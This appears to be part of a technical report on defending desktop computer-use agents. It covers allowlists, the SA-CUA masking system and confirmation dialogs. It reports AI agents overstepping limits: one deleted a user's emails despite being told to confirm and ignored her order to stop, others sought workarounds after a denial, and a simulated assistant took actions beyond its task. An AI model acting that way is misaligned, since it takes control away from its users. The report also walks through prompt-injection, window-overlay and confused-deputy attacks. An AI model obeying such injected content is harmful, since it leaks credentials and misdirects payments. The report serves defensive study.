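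Seip and colleagues describe two similar benchmarks. OS-Harm (2025) extends the OSWorld tasks with deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injections and misbehaviour by the model. RedTeamCUA places malicious content in an environment that combines websites with a desktop operating system. This combination is useful for testing desktop agents because an attack that begins on a web page can damage local files.

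Results from such tests on one agent are hard to apply to another, even when both use the same model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, from October 2025, cautions that computer-use evaluations are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions. It lists two scores for OpenAI's agent on the same benchmark of ordinary web tasks, 61.3% from the official leaderboard and 44.3% from a test by the company Browserbase. Those scores measure ability, but safety results probably vary at least as much.

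The published RiOSWorld rates also don't isolate the effect of the accessibility tree. Yang and colleagues let agents observe either screenshots alone or screenshots with the tree, but the rates above compare models, not these two settings. A direct test would give one model the same risky tasks with and without the tree.

### Software that borrows the agent's permissions

A confused deputy is a program whose legitimate privileges can be used by someone who lacks them. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user who doesn't have that permission names the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites it.

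An agent that obeys a prompt injection is one kind of confused deputy. An agent can also become one by obeying other software already running on the computer, and the language model may play no part in this. Malware that arrives on a Mac normally has no Accessibility permission, and requesting it could alert the user. If the malware can send commands to an agent that already has the permission, it can use the agent's access instead of requesting its own.

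Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, which studies macOS security, found that a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, CVE-2026-100754, let malware take control of the app. OpenAI reported the flaw on 25 September 2026 and fixed it in version 26.924.20706, according to the news site Infobae, citing WIRED.

The app's components check one another's digital signatures to keep out commands from other software. Wardle found that one component accepted commands from an untrusted source and could pass them to the main program. The app also checked which programs had led to a request, but malware could satisfy that check. The commands then appeared to come from ChatGPT.

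An attacker could use the flaw to read the stored conversations and make ChatGPT open a browser or other sensitive applications. The French technology site Clubic explains that macOS treated these requests as legitimate instructions from OpenAI's software, so the victim saw no warning. Wardle compared AI agents to a building's caretaker, who has the keys to every room.

The attack required malware already on the Mac, and there were no reports that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. Malware can do a lot of damage without an agent, so the flaw mattered mainly because it also gave access to the conversations and to whatever the user had allowed ChatGPT to do. Those permissions could be extensive, since Clubic reports that many users had given the app Full Disk Access. Neither Infobae nor Clubic describes an attack that used the accessibility tree.

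Clubic also criticises OpenAI for not putting the app in Apple's sandbox, which Apple recommends for software that handles private data. An agent that needs the accessibility interface can't run in the sandbox, so its developer has to protect the connections between its components without that extra barrier.

Wardle has also found problems in other AI software for the Mac. Meta has fixed a flaw in Muse's dictation that could expose an authentication token, which proves to a server that the user has logged in. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was still examining another report from Wardle about the connection between ChatGPT and its always-on assistant, Dots.

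Assistive technology had the same weakness before agents came along. *macOS Flaw Enables Silent Bypass of Apple Privacy Controls* (Underhill, 2026) describes CVE-2025-43530, a flaw involving Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver. macOS gave VoiceOver's services broad access because Apple had signed them, but it didn't properly check whether someone had altered them. Malware could use that access to read private files and record from the microphone without triggering a permission request. Apple patched the flaw in macOS 26.2, and Underhill reports no known attacks.

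On Windows and most Linux desktops, malware gains less by using an agent's access, because it can usually read and operate the user's other programs directly. Malware would still benefit from reaching an agent that runs with higher privileges than its own, or one that stores conversations and logins to online services.

Tree control and screenshot control are about equally exposed to an intruder who takes over the agent and uses its permissions. With screenshots, the intruder can read a bank page and click on it. The tree provides the text directly and allows actions in background windows, which is more convenient for the intruder but leads to much the same damage.

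### Private data in the tree

An agent can expose private data even when it does its task correctly. To press Send in a mail program, it may capture the whole window, including the senders, subjects and first lines of unrelated messages. If the model runs on a provider's servers, all of this text leaves the computer. It may then remain in a conversation history or a log, where an attacker or a careless employee could find it.

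One-time codes are especially sensitive because many services use them to stop a thief who knows only the password from logging in. An agent that can read the user's email program or the Messages app on a Mac can also read the codes that arrive there. Someone who controls the agent through a prompt injection could request a password reset, have the agent read the code, and use it to take over the account.

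Google's documentation warns that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication information when it controls a Mac, according to *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026). The article is a second-hand account on a minor news site, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording of Google's warning.

Passwords have somewhat better protection than one-time codes, which are often entered in normal text fields. All three operating systems can mark a standard password field in the accessibility tree, and such a field normally exposes dots or nothing instead of its contents. This helps only if the developer used a standard field. The password may also become readable when the user clicks a button to show it, or when a password manager displays it as ordinary text.

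Hiding the contents of a field also doesn't protect a password that the user has given to the agent. In the login test by Johnson and colleagues, the agent already had the username and password because it was supposed to log in with them. The planted string made the agent send them elsewhere, and the agent didn't need to read them from the page to do this.

Much of the exposed data belongs to people who never agreed to its collection. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports this concern about a feature that lets ChatGPT search Apple Messages with only the Mac user's permission. An agent that reads a mail window raises the same issue, and a company whose agent reads customers' messages may also have legal duties to those customers.

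The data an app stores can create a further risk. In August 2026, OpenAI added an optional ChatGPT feature that records the user's clicks and typing, which the company's servers turn into summaries. Clubic, citing Cybersecurity News, reports that the app stores these summaries in unencrypted files that any program running under the user's account can read. Malware could collect them without taking control of ChatGPT or asking for the Accessibility permission. The raw recordings can also stay on the computer for up to 48 hours.

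The accessibility tree usually exposes more of a single window than a screenshot does, because it can include text outside the visible area. Text in the tree is also easier to search and copy than text in an image.

A screenshot of the whole screen may also expose information outside the accounting program, such as a notification with a one-time code or a private chat. A tool that reads only the accounting window's tree would avoid exposing either. It could also remove elements the task doesn't need before sending anything to the model, so the bookkeeper's agent might receive only the invoice number, the date field and the Save button. Removing private text from an image is harder, because the tool has to find that text first.

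## Allowlists of applications, actions and screen regions

An allowlist specifies what an agent may do and blocks everything else. It can cover whole applications, single actions within an application, or the parts of the screen that the agent may read and click. Products in 2026 mostly use allowlists of applications. To enforce finer rules, a tool must identify each control, which it can often do using the accessibility tree.

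### How products ask about each application

Codex, Copilot and Claude all ask the user before they operate a particular program, even if they already have the operating system's permissions. For example, when a task needs a bookkeeper's accounting program, Codex asks the bookkeeper for approval to use it.

The user can answer "Always allow", and Codex will then use that application in later tasks without asking. Codex's settings list these applications, and the user can remove them there. The saved approval applies to any task, so if the bookkeeper chooses "Always allow" for the mail client to send one invoice, Codex can use it a month later for something unrelated.

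A saved approval matters more if the user has also turned on locked use, a feature that lets Codex work after the Mac's screen has locked. A task started from another device could then operate the mail client with nobody at the desk. Codex briefly unlocks the Mac for the task, covers the displays, and locks the Mac again if it detects keyboard or mouse input.

Copilot offers a similar choice, and GitHub lets users review or reset the applications they always allow. Claude Code keeps approvals only until the session ends. Its prompt lists the applications Claude wants to control, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and how many other applications it will hide while it works. Hiding them keeps unrelated windows out of screenshots and away from misplaced clicks.

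| Product | How long an approval can last | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Until the user removes it | No terminal programs, no control of Codex itself, no administrator logins or permission prompts |
| Copilot | Until the user resets it | None named in GitHub's announcement |
| Claude Code, command line | The current session | Browsers and trading platforms are view-only; terminals and code editors are click-only |

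Panaversity, an education site, reports that click-only access lets Claude click and scroll but not type or use keyboard shortcuts, and that users can't move an application to another category. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, which covers the desktop app, is stricter about trading platforms, listing them and cryptocurrency apps among the programs that Claude can't use by default. Users can also add programs to a blocklist, and the app then automatically refuses Claude's requests for them.

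According to *Work in desktop apps*, users of OpenWork, a smaller product, approve one window rather than a whole application and choose how the agent can help there. The bookkeeper, for example, could approve the invoice window without the rest of the accounting program.

Companies can set the list for their employees. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that an administrator chooses a default of Allow or Block and then adds rules for individual applications. If two rules match, Block takes precedence, and employees can't override the result. The administrator can also stop employees from saving "Always allow" approvals. To limit the bookkeeper's Codex to the accounting program and the mail client, the administrator would set the default to Block and add two Allow rules.

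Codex reads a company's policies from top to bottom, and a policy marked "Stops after match" makes it skip all the policies below, including the company-wide one. A policy for the finance team could therefore cancel a general ban on browsers by accident. Administrators can also turn desktop control off entirely, for example in the settings file that OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes.

### Identifying the program

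A tool that enforces an allowlist of applications has to identify each program. The window title is poor evidence because the program sets it. Browsers usually show the title of the current web page there, so an attacker could give a page the same title as an allowed accounting program. File names are also poor evidence because anyone can rename a file.

A code signature is much harder to fake. The developer signs the program with a private key, and the operating system can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed the code since. The tool should find the process that owns the window and check that process's signature.

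OpenAI identifies ordinary Windows programs by their verified publisher and product details, and warns that a file name alone isn't enough. Its rules identify Mac applications by the bundle identifier, a name such as `com.example.ledger` that the developer writes into the application. Another developer can write the same name into a different application, so the identifier is reliable only if the tool also checks the application's signature. OpenAI's instructions for administrators don't mention such a check on the Mac.

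Some older business programs have no signature. A tool can identify them by hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file, but the hash changes with every update, so someone has to approve each new version.

Even a valid signature identifies only the program, not the content it displays. A remote desktop client has the same signature whichever programs the user runs on the other machine, and a browser has the same signature on every website. Codex therefore has separate site rules for its browser tool, which identify a site by its protocol, host and port. OpenAI presents them as rules for that tool, so they may not apply when Codex operates Chrome as an ordinary desktop application. Blocking Chrome in the application rules would prevent Codex from operating it that way.

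### How an approved application reaches further

Some applications give access to most of the computer. Before Claude Code users approve these applications, Anthropic warns them that terminals and code editors are equivalent to shell access, that Finder can read or write any file, and that System Settings can change the system. Users can still approve all of them. Codex does not automate terminals, because an agent could use one to bypass Codex's security rules.

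Claude's click-only access to code editors is a compromise that probably leaves a security gap. An agent that can't type in an editor may still be able to click the editor's Run button, which executes the open file. If the agent can also edit files through its shell, it controls what the button runs.

View-only access to a browser has a similar weakness. The agent can't click anything on a bank's website, but it can read the balance and type it into an email in an approved mail client.

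An approved application can also open one that the user hasn't approved. In an example from Anthropic, Claude clicks a link in an approved email program and the link opens in Chrome, which isn't approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening a link can itself do harm, because the address can carry private data to an attacker's server, or the page can start a download.

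Two approvals that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. The bookkeeper's task needs both the accounting program and the mail client. A prompt injection could cause the agent to export the customer list from the accounting program and attach it to an email, all within the approved applications.

The agent may be able to bypass the list altogether by using the shell. In Codex, application approvals don't cover file access or shell commands, which follow the conversation's sandbox and approval settings. Copilot has an option that approves all tools automatically. GitHub warns that Copilot can then run any shell command the user can, without asking. Under such settings, the agent could send an email with a one-line command even if the bookkeeper had refused it access to the mail client.

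If a Mac's terminal has the Accessibility permission, a script that the agent runs there can press the Send button regardless of the desktop tool's allowlist.

The shell therefore needs its own rules. In an example from GitHub, Copilot may run the version-control program git but not `git push`, which would publish the changes. The example also limits which tools Copilot has at all. That limit is important because blocking one command doesn't help much if the agent can write a program that does the same thing.

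### Where a rule takes effect

A developer can put a rule in the model's instructions or training, in the tool that carries out the model's actions, or in the operating system.

Rules given to the model are the most flexible. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds and deleting files, and Claude can apply these rules in programs that nobody had in mind during training. But the model processes such rules along with the rest of its input, which may include injected text written to persuade it to make an exception. Anthropic says these safeguards aren't absolute and that users shouldn't rely on them instead of blocking sensitive applications.

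A rule enforced by the tool doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic explains that in its computer-use API, the model only requests a click or a keystroke, and the developer's application carries it out. The application can refuse the request even if a prompt injection has persuaded the model to make it. But the rule covers only requests that pass through the tool. An agent with an unrestricted shell can bypass the tool, and may also be able to edit the file where the tool stores its rules.

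The operating system can restrict everything a program does, whichever component makes the request, so the per-application limits in macOS 27.3 should also cover a script that runs under the agent's own permission. But only macOS has such limits, and they apply only to whole applications.

The three controls have different enough weaknesses that it makes sense to use them all. For the bookkeeper, macOS could limit the agent to two applications, the desktop tool could limit what the agent does inside them, and the model could check for anything the rules don't cover. The shell should be off, since changing a due date doesn't require it.

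### Rules for single actions

Codex's application rules can't allow a mail client while forbidding its Send button. To enforce such a rule, a tool has to identify the button, which it can do from the accessibility tree but not from coordinates alone.

Suppose the bookkeeper wants the agent to prepare invoices but not send them. A policy for the accounting program, here called Ledger, could look like this:

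```
program   "Ledger", signed by Example Software Ltd
window    invoice form

allow     read        any element
allow     set value   any Edit element
allow     press       Button "Save"
deny      press       Button "Send"
default   deny
```

The tool would check each action against the allowlist just before carrying it out. HCU, the interface from Wang and colleagues, already checks an element's identity at that moment, so a developer could add the allowlist check there.

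```
for each requested action:

    find the program that owns the window and check its signature

    if the action names an element:    use that element
    if the action is a click at (x, y): ask the system what is there
    if the action is a key press:      refuse

    refuse if the element has no role or no name
    refuse unless a rule allows this action on this element
    otherwise, perform the action
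```

An update might rename the Send button "Email invoice", so the rule against "Send" would no longer match. A policy that only listed forbidden buttons would then let the agent email the customer. This policy blocks the press because no rule allows "Email invoice". It must compare whole names, because a rule that accepted any name containing "Save" would also accept "Save and send".

Names also change with the program's display language. Many elements have an internal identifier, supplied by the developer, that stays the same in every language, so it is a better basis for a rule than the name.

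The agent might instead press Ctrl+Enter, which sends the invoice in many programs. A key press doesn't identify an element, so the tool can't look up what the key press will do. The policy therefore refuses all key presses, and the agent sets values through the accessibility interface.

If a program registers a new date only after keystrokes, the bookkeeper could allow digits and hyphens in the date field instead of refusing all keys. The tool would still have to refuse line breaks in typed text, because a line break acts like the Return key and may press the window's default button.

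If the tool looks up the element at a click's coordinates, as Thota's prototype for Windows can, it can block a click on the Send button. If the accessibility tree has no element there because the program drew the button itself, the tool should refuse the click. The window could still change between the lookup and the click. The tool can avoid this problem by performing a native action on the element it just checked instead of clicking the coordinates.

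An agent that works almost entirely through screenshots, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the HCU tests, would need this lookup for nearly every action. In a program with a poor accessibility tree, the policy would stop the agent from working at all.

This policy has two gaps that better matching wouldn't close. The first is that a permitted action can do more than its name suggests. If Ledger is set to email each invoice when it is saved, an agent allowed to press Save can also send invoices. The bookkeeper would have to know about this setting and turn it off.

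The second gap is that the agent may enter any value in any field, including the bank account number printed on the invoice. If an attacker's injection changed that number and the bookkeeper sent the invoice, the customer's payment would go to the attacker. Limiting the rule to the "Due date" field would prevent this, but the bookkeeper would then need a different policy for each kind of task. Even the narrower rule wouldn't ensure that the date came from the bookkeeper rather than from a stranger's email.

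### SA-CUA: showing the model only trusted parts of the screen

In October 2026, Seip and colleagues presented SA-CUA, a research system that tracks where content comes from. It hides everything on the screen that an outsider could have written, and it checks any value from a hidden area before the agent acts on it.

SA-CUA divides the work between two models, a planner and a reader, an arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planner chooses every action and receives only trusted content. The reader processes the whole screen, so an injection can mislead it, but it has no way to click or type.

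The system needs a definition of trusted content. Seip and colleagues count a part of the screen as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it shows. A forum post is user-generated, and so is its timestamp, because the post's author chose when to post, but the "Reply" button next to the post is not.

**Writing the rules.** Before SA-CUA can uncover anything, it needs rules for the website or application. A language model receives the accessibility tree with every text replaced by its length, so a page can't use its text to influence the rules. The model proposes parts of the tree to trust, such as this one for the question site Stack Overflow:

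```
element:  role "landmark", class "s-topbar"
verdict:  trusted
```

The model then receives a count of the elements each rule covers and revises the rules. In a final audit, it receives the real text and checks for anything the operator didn't write. The audit can delete rules but not add any, so text on the page can't expand what SA-CUA treats as trusted. SA-CUA saves the rules and reuses them for pages of the same type, such as all posts in a forum.

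At each step, SA-CUA takes a screenshot, reads the accessibility tree and blacks out any page or document content that no rule marks as trusted. The browser's address bar, a program's own menus and toolbars, and files that the system has recorded as the user's own stay visible. Short values that match fixed patterns, such as prices and dates, also stay visible because they can't contain an instruction.

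SA-CUA starts from a black screen, which protects against gaps in the tree. If an element is missing from the tree, that part of the screen stays black by default, and the planner receives less information than it could. The planner also never receives the tree itself, so instructions hidden in a button's accessible name don't reach it directly, as they can with an agent that reads the tree.

When the planner needs something from a masked area, it asks the reader for a specific type of value, such as an email address or a file name. SA-CUA refuses free text because it could carry an injection. It gives the planner only a placeholder for the answer. The planner can report the value to the user, but can't use it in an action until the value has passed a check.

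SA-CUA checks a value as well as its type, because a false email address has the same form as a real one. It works out what the value should be from trusted sources, such as the user's instruction, a contact book, approved websites and the planner's own knowledge. It does this without looking at the candidate value, then compares the two with ordinary code. An attacker can make the check fail, but can't use persuasive text to get a false value accepted.

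In one test, a forum thread linked to a Vim plugin by the developer tpope, but the link misspelled the name as "tpepe". The address the model generated from memory did not match the one on the screen, so the check failed. SA-CUA then confirmed the address from memory with GitHub and downloaded the real plugin.

SA-CUA checks shell commands more strictly. It splits a command into its parts, checks each one, and refuses any program that needs powers the planner didn't request. In another test, an injected forum comment tried to make the agent shut down the computer's printing service before downloading some code. SA-CUA allows the download but refuses the shutdown.

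SA-CUA blocks clicks on masked areas. It also blocks keystrokes while a masked element has keyboard focus, except for the terminal and shortcuts that switch windows. The planner can request access to a masked element it needs if the element is either a standard control, such as a message box, or a row from a known sender.

In a phishing test in the Thunderbird mail program, for example, the user wants to send a sales report to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and the inbox contains messages from her and from an impostor with a Gmail address. All senders and subjects start out masked. SA-CUA takes the colleague's address from the contact book and uncovers only the row with exactly that address, so the planner can't click on the impostor's message. An unprotected agent sent the report to the impostor.

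### What SA-CUA was tested against

Seip and colleagues compare SA-CUA mainly with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier system that also has a planner and a reader. CaMeL-CUA's planner writes a complete program for the task before the system reads the screen, so injected text can't change the plan, but the planner also can't adapt to what is on the screen. In the Lisa Wong task, it planned to open whichever matching message came up and guessed a file name that didn't exist.

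No attack succeeded against either system. With Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, 46.2% of the attacks in the second test set below succeeded against the unprotected agent. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed with that model.

| Test set | Tasks | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection separate from the task | 42 | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Injection posing as a step of the task | 65 | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
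| False value in place of the right one | 78 | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld, no attack | 36 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Simple websites, no attack | 99 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA completed far more tasks than CaMeL-CUA in every set. It completed almost as many as the unprotected agent in the tests with attacks, but only a little over half as many in the two sets without attacks. Those two sets are probably the better guide to everyday work, because the researchers didn't design them around SA-CUA's checks. The results with a second planner, GPT-5.6-Luna, follow much the same pattern.

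The 86.2% figure is also based on the assumption that users will clarify vague requests. SA-CUA rejects requests such as "follow the instructions on screen" because they don't specify the right values. In the tests, the researchers automatically replaced these requests with more precise ones. With Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 98.7% of the tasks whose instructions gave the exact value, but 83.3% of those that only described it.

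The absence of successful attacks in the 185 tasks is encouraging, but if the tasks were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. The tasks also don't include an attacker who studies SA-CUA's rules to find an element they wrongly treat as trusted.

The case for SA-CUA depends more on how well its rules separate trusted from untrusted content. Seip and colleagues hand-labelled 160 screens containing 6,467 untrusted elements that could carry free text, and SA-CUA masked all of these elements. Without the final audit, six stayed visible. When the researchers applied the rules for one type of page to another type on the same site, 4.8% of the free-text elements became visible, so SA-CUA never shares rules between types of web page.

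On web pages, SA-CUA also hid 56% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules.

Untrusted content masking (UCM), another earlier system, instead starts with the whole page visible and hides the parts marked as untrusted. In a test where a language model had to work out which parts to hide, UCM hid only about 5% of the trusted elements but left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text visible. UCM can also use labels from the website's owner, which could work much better, but few attackers would choose a site whose owner had labelled it carefully. UCM reads the page's own code, so it works only in browsers, whereas SA-CUA can use the accessibility tree of a native program.

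Seip and colleagues didn't run UCM as a complete agent, but they tested something close to it, a version of SA-CUA without the value checks and the block on clicks. Attacks succeeded on about one of the 65 tasks in the second set and three of the 78 in the third. Masking alone therefore seems to stop most attacks, at least in a single run, and the other checks deal with false values.

### Assumptions, failures and cost

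SA-CUA protects against outsiders who post or send content, but not against someone who breaks into a trusted website or changes a program. The user must first list trusted websites and contacts. Although anyone can publish on GitHub, Seip and colleagues also accept it as a source for checking values because some tasks would otherwise be impossible.

SA-CUA prevents outsiders from steering the agent, but it doesn't prevent leaks of confidential information. A planner that gets the task wrong could still post such information on a public forum without violating any of SA-CUA's rules.

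SA-CUA cannot complete some tasks by design. In one test, the user asked the agent to send $100 to a shop, using the correct account number. The number appeared only on an untrusted page, so SA-CUA had nothing to check it against and couldn't make the payment. The unprotected agent completed the task, but it would presumably also have paid a fraudster who had changed the number.

Other failures come from the masking. The planner sometimes identified the information it needed but couldn't determine which black rectangle covered it, and kept sending requests until it ran out of turns. In the terminal, SA-CUA masks the output of some of the agent's own commands because those commands could have printed anything.

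SA-CUA did worst on email, completing only 8% of the Thunderbird tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna. These tasks resemble the bookkeeper's work. In some of them, the agent had to collect invoices from named suppliers and forward them to a colleague, while a fake invoice arrived from acme-suppliers.com instead of acme-supplies.com. The agent forwarded none of the fake invoices, but it failed to complete most of the tasks with either model.

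The bookkeeper's due date would be an easier case because the new date comes from the bookkeeper's own instruction and so needs no check. SA-CUA would still have to recognise the date field as part of the accounting program rather than outside content. Seip and colleagues didn't test it on accounting software.

SA-CUA also uses far more tokens than the unprotected agent. With GPT-5.6-Luna, its planner used about 580,000 per completed task, 7.5 times as many. Caching reduces the difference to 4.2 times. Almost three quarters of the tokens are fixed instructions about the checks, which SA-CUA resends with every request. A model trained to work this way might therefore need far fewer tokens. Writing a set of rules takes another 59,000 tokens on average, but only once for each type of page.

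Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how well the model resists injections without help. The researchers ran ten of their harder attacks against Claude with Anthropic's own protections enabled. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending the sales report to the false Lisa Wong. Ten attacks are too few to establish how reliably Opus 5 resists them, since a model that fails one time in ten would still resist all ten in about a third of such tests.

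## Confirmation steps

At a confirmation step, the agent stops before a specified action and continues only if a person approves it. An allowlist can permit the bookkeeper's agent to press Send, but a person still needs to decide whether this invoice should go to this customer today.

A confirmation step works only if the agent's tool enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

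### What a dialog has to show

A person who approves an action needs to know what the agent will do, which control it will use, what content is involved and what will happen as a result. For the bookkeeper's invoice, a dialog could look like this:

```
Action:    press
Element:   Button "Send", invoice form, Ledger
Content:   Invoice 2041, due 15 January 2027
           to accounts@northfield.example
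Effect:    emails the customer; cannot be recalled
```

If the confirmation step didn't show the email's content, the bookkeeper would approve it without seeing the address, which a fraudster may have changed. If it didn't show the effect of clicking Send, the bookkeeper might expect the button to open a draft first.

Many approval prompts show too little for the user to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. A request to click at (486, 280) would be just as uninformative, because the coordinates don't show what is being clicked.

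The accessibility tree lets a tool name the control and quote its value when asking the user to confirm an action. Osaurus, a Mac program for running AI agents, works mainly from the tree. According to Osaurus's *Computer Use*, the program's confirmation card shows the application, the action, the target and any text the agent is about to type. The user has to work out what pressing a button will do from its name. The card for pressing Send may not show the recipient, because that action involves no typing.

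An action's effect can also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents a dialog that links a request to the agent's previous actions and shows their combined consequences. If the agent asked to attach a file to an email, such a dialog could show that the file was a customer list the agent had exported two minutes earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

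The accessibility tree can mislead the person as well as the model, because the application or web page supplies the names in it. A web page could draw a button that reads "Pay now" and give it the accessible name "Save draft". If the confirmation dialog quoted that name, the bookkeeper would think they were only approving saving a draft. Showing a small picture of the button beside its name would reveal the mismatch. The tool should also shorten long names, since a page could use one to add a reassuring sentence to the dialog.

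The model's own description of an action is an even worse source for the text of the confirmation dialog, because a prompt injection that makes the model send a file can also make it describe the file as harmless.

### When products ask

Osaurus sorts actions into reading, navigation, edits and consequential actions, and lets the user choose which need approval. The default setting, Balanced, lets the agent read and navigate freely but requires approval for every edit and consequential action. Cautious also requires approval for navigation, while Trusted requires it only for consequential actions.

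Codex mainly asks for permission once per application. OpenAI says Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions but doesn't list them, so a user can't be sure that Codex will ask before pressing Send.

Google says users of Gemini for Mac approve "key actions" before they happen. Appleosophy, citing Bloomberg, reports that Gemini pauses for logins, payments and sensitive actions. Lautier, in *Gemini peut maintenant utiliser votre Mac à votre place*, adds that it hands control back to the user for logins and payments. Handing back control is safer than asking for approval because the agent never has to handle the password or card number.

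OpenWork has the fewest prompts. Once the user has granted the macOS permissions, it requires no further approval and relies on the user to watch, take over or stop the agent. Another page of its documentation still describes approving each window.

The table applies these policies to four actions: opening the invoice, setting the due date, pressing Save and pressing Send.

| Policy | Example | Prompts |
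|---|---|---|
| Ask before everything except reading | Osaurus, Cautious | 4 |
| Ask before every change | Osaurus, Balanced | 3 |
| Ask before consequential actions | Osaurus, Trusted | 1 |
| Ask before "key actions" | Gemini for Mac | Probably 1 |
| Ask once per application | Codex | 1 at first use, none after "Always allow"; perhaps 1 more for Send |
| Don't ask | OpenWork | 0 |

Asking for confirmation only before consequential actions looks like the best choice for this task, since the bookkeeper can correct a wrong date until the invoice goes out. But the tool has to identify which actions are consequential. Osaurus relies partly on the button's label. It always treats Send, Delete and Purchase as consequential, and treats a plain Save or OK, or a button with only an icon, as at least an edit. Its classifier can raise an action's category but never lower it. If a web page presented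 its payment button as a link called "Next", Osaurus might still treat the click as navigation and not ask for confirmation.

Letting the model decide when to ask is even less reliable. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a fact on one page made a later confirmation harmful. When the task required visiting that page, a DeepSeek model received the fact in every run but still made the harmful confirmation in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared.

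A refusal also has to cover other ways of performing the same action. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way after a user denies a request. If the bookkeeper refuses to let the agent press Send, the tool should also block keyboard shortcuts and shell commands that would send the invoice.

### Between approval and execution

A target can change during the delay between an agent's check and its action. Security researchers call this delay a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes the problem in an agent that plans from a fixed snapshot of a web page.

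In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the gap on ten Linux desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.5 seconds, with a maximum of 13.2. These times don't include a person's decision, so if the bookkeeper answers a dialog after a phone call, the gap may be ten minutes.

Xu also showed how an attacker could exploit the gap of a few seconds between an agent's screenshot and its click. A malicious program on the same desktop kept a window hidden, then raised it over a "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot. In all 45 trials, Claude clicked on the attacker's window, which in one version was a prompt to confirm a $9,999 transfer. The window was positioned where Claude usually clicks. GPT-4o hit it 57.8% of the time and Qwen3.6-plus never did, though an attacker could move the window to where either model usually clicks.

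Just before each click, Xu's defensive tool compares the area around the target, the whole screen and the list of windows with their earlier state. It stopped all 180 attacks that used windows, with no false alarms and a delay of less than 0.1 seconds. False alarms are probably more common on a busy office desktop, where new messages and moving content keep changing the screen.

The same check caught almost none of the attacks in which a transparent layer covered the web page and redirected the order when the agent clicked. A native action on the button would probably bypass such a layer, but it wouldn't help if the page had changed where the button sends the order.

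A confirmation step needs a stricter check than an ordinary click, because the person has approved particular content as well as a particular button. HCU's guard can confirm that Send is still the same element, but the form may now show another invoice. The tool should compare everything that the dialog quoted:

```
when the person approves:

    look up the button again
    read the invoice number, due date and recipient again

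    if anything differs from the dialog:
        discard the approval and ask again

    otherwise, press the button immediately
```

Each approval should also work only once. Vellum applies a related rule on its virtual desktop, where every action must refer to the latest observation, and the agent needs a new observation after a user takes control.

### How often people catch a bad request

A person who sees the same kind of prompt many times may stop reading it. Seip and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite work on it from 2009.

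Apple met the same objection in 2024, when a beta of macOS 15 asked users every week, and after every restart or logout, whether each app could keep recording the screen. After complaints from developers, testers and the press, Apple made the prompts monthly and dropped the ones after restarts and logouts. TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* argued that even monthly prompts would teach people to ignore warnings. Its writer didn't understand the new text, which described an app as "requesting to bypass the system private window picker". The article gave no measurements, but some now exist for agents.

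Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest study. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure doesn't show how many approvals are mistakes.

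Anthropic had a reason to publish these results, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and they were judging shell commands, which can be harder to understand than a request to press Send. Their detection rate is therefore a reason for caution about permission prompts in general, but a poor estimate for a well-designed desktop dialog.

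Yan's study is closer to the bookkeeper's situation. Its 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action, another saw only the requests that an automatic reviewer passed on, and the third wrote its own rules in advance.

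| How participants gave permission | Average prompts | Requests beyond the task that they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Automatic review first | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Their own rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% |

All the prompts used plain language, so unclear wording doesn't explain the results. Some participants may have thought the extra actions were useful. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. No real money or files were at stake, which may also have made people more willing to approve the actions.

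People may not notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that the 12 users it studied could describe reduced oversight but might not recognise it as it happened. Similarly, the people in Yan's study reported a high sense of control under all three arrangements.

### Forty prompts or three

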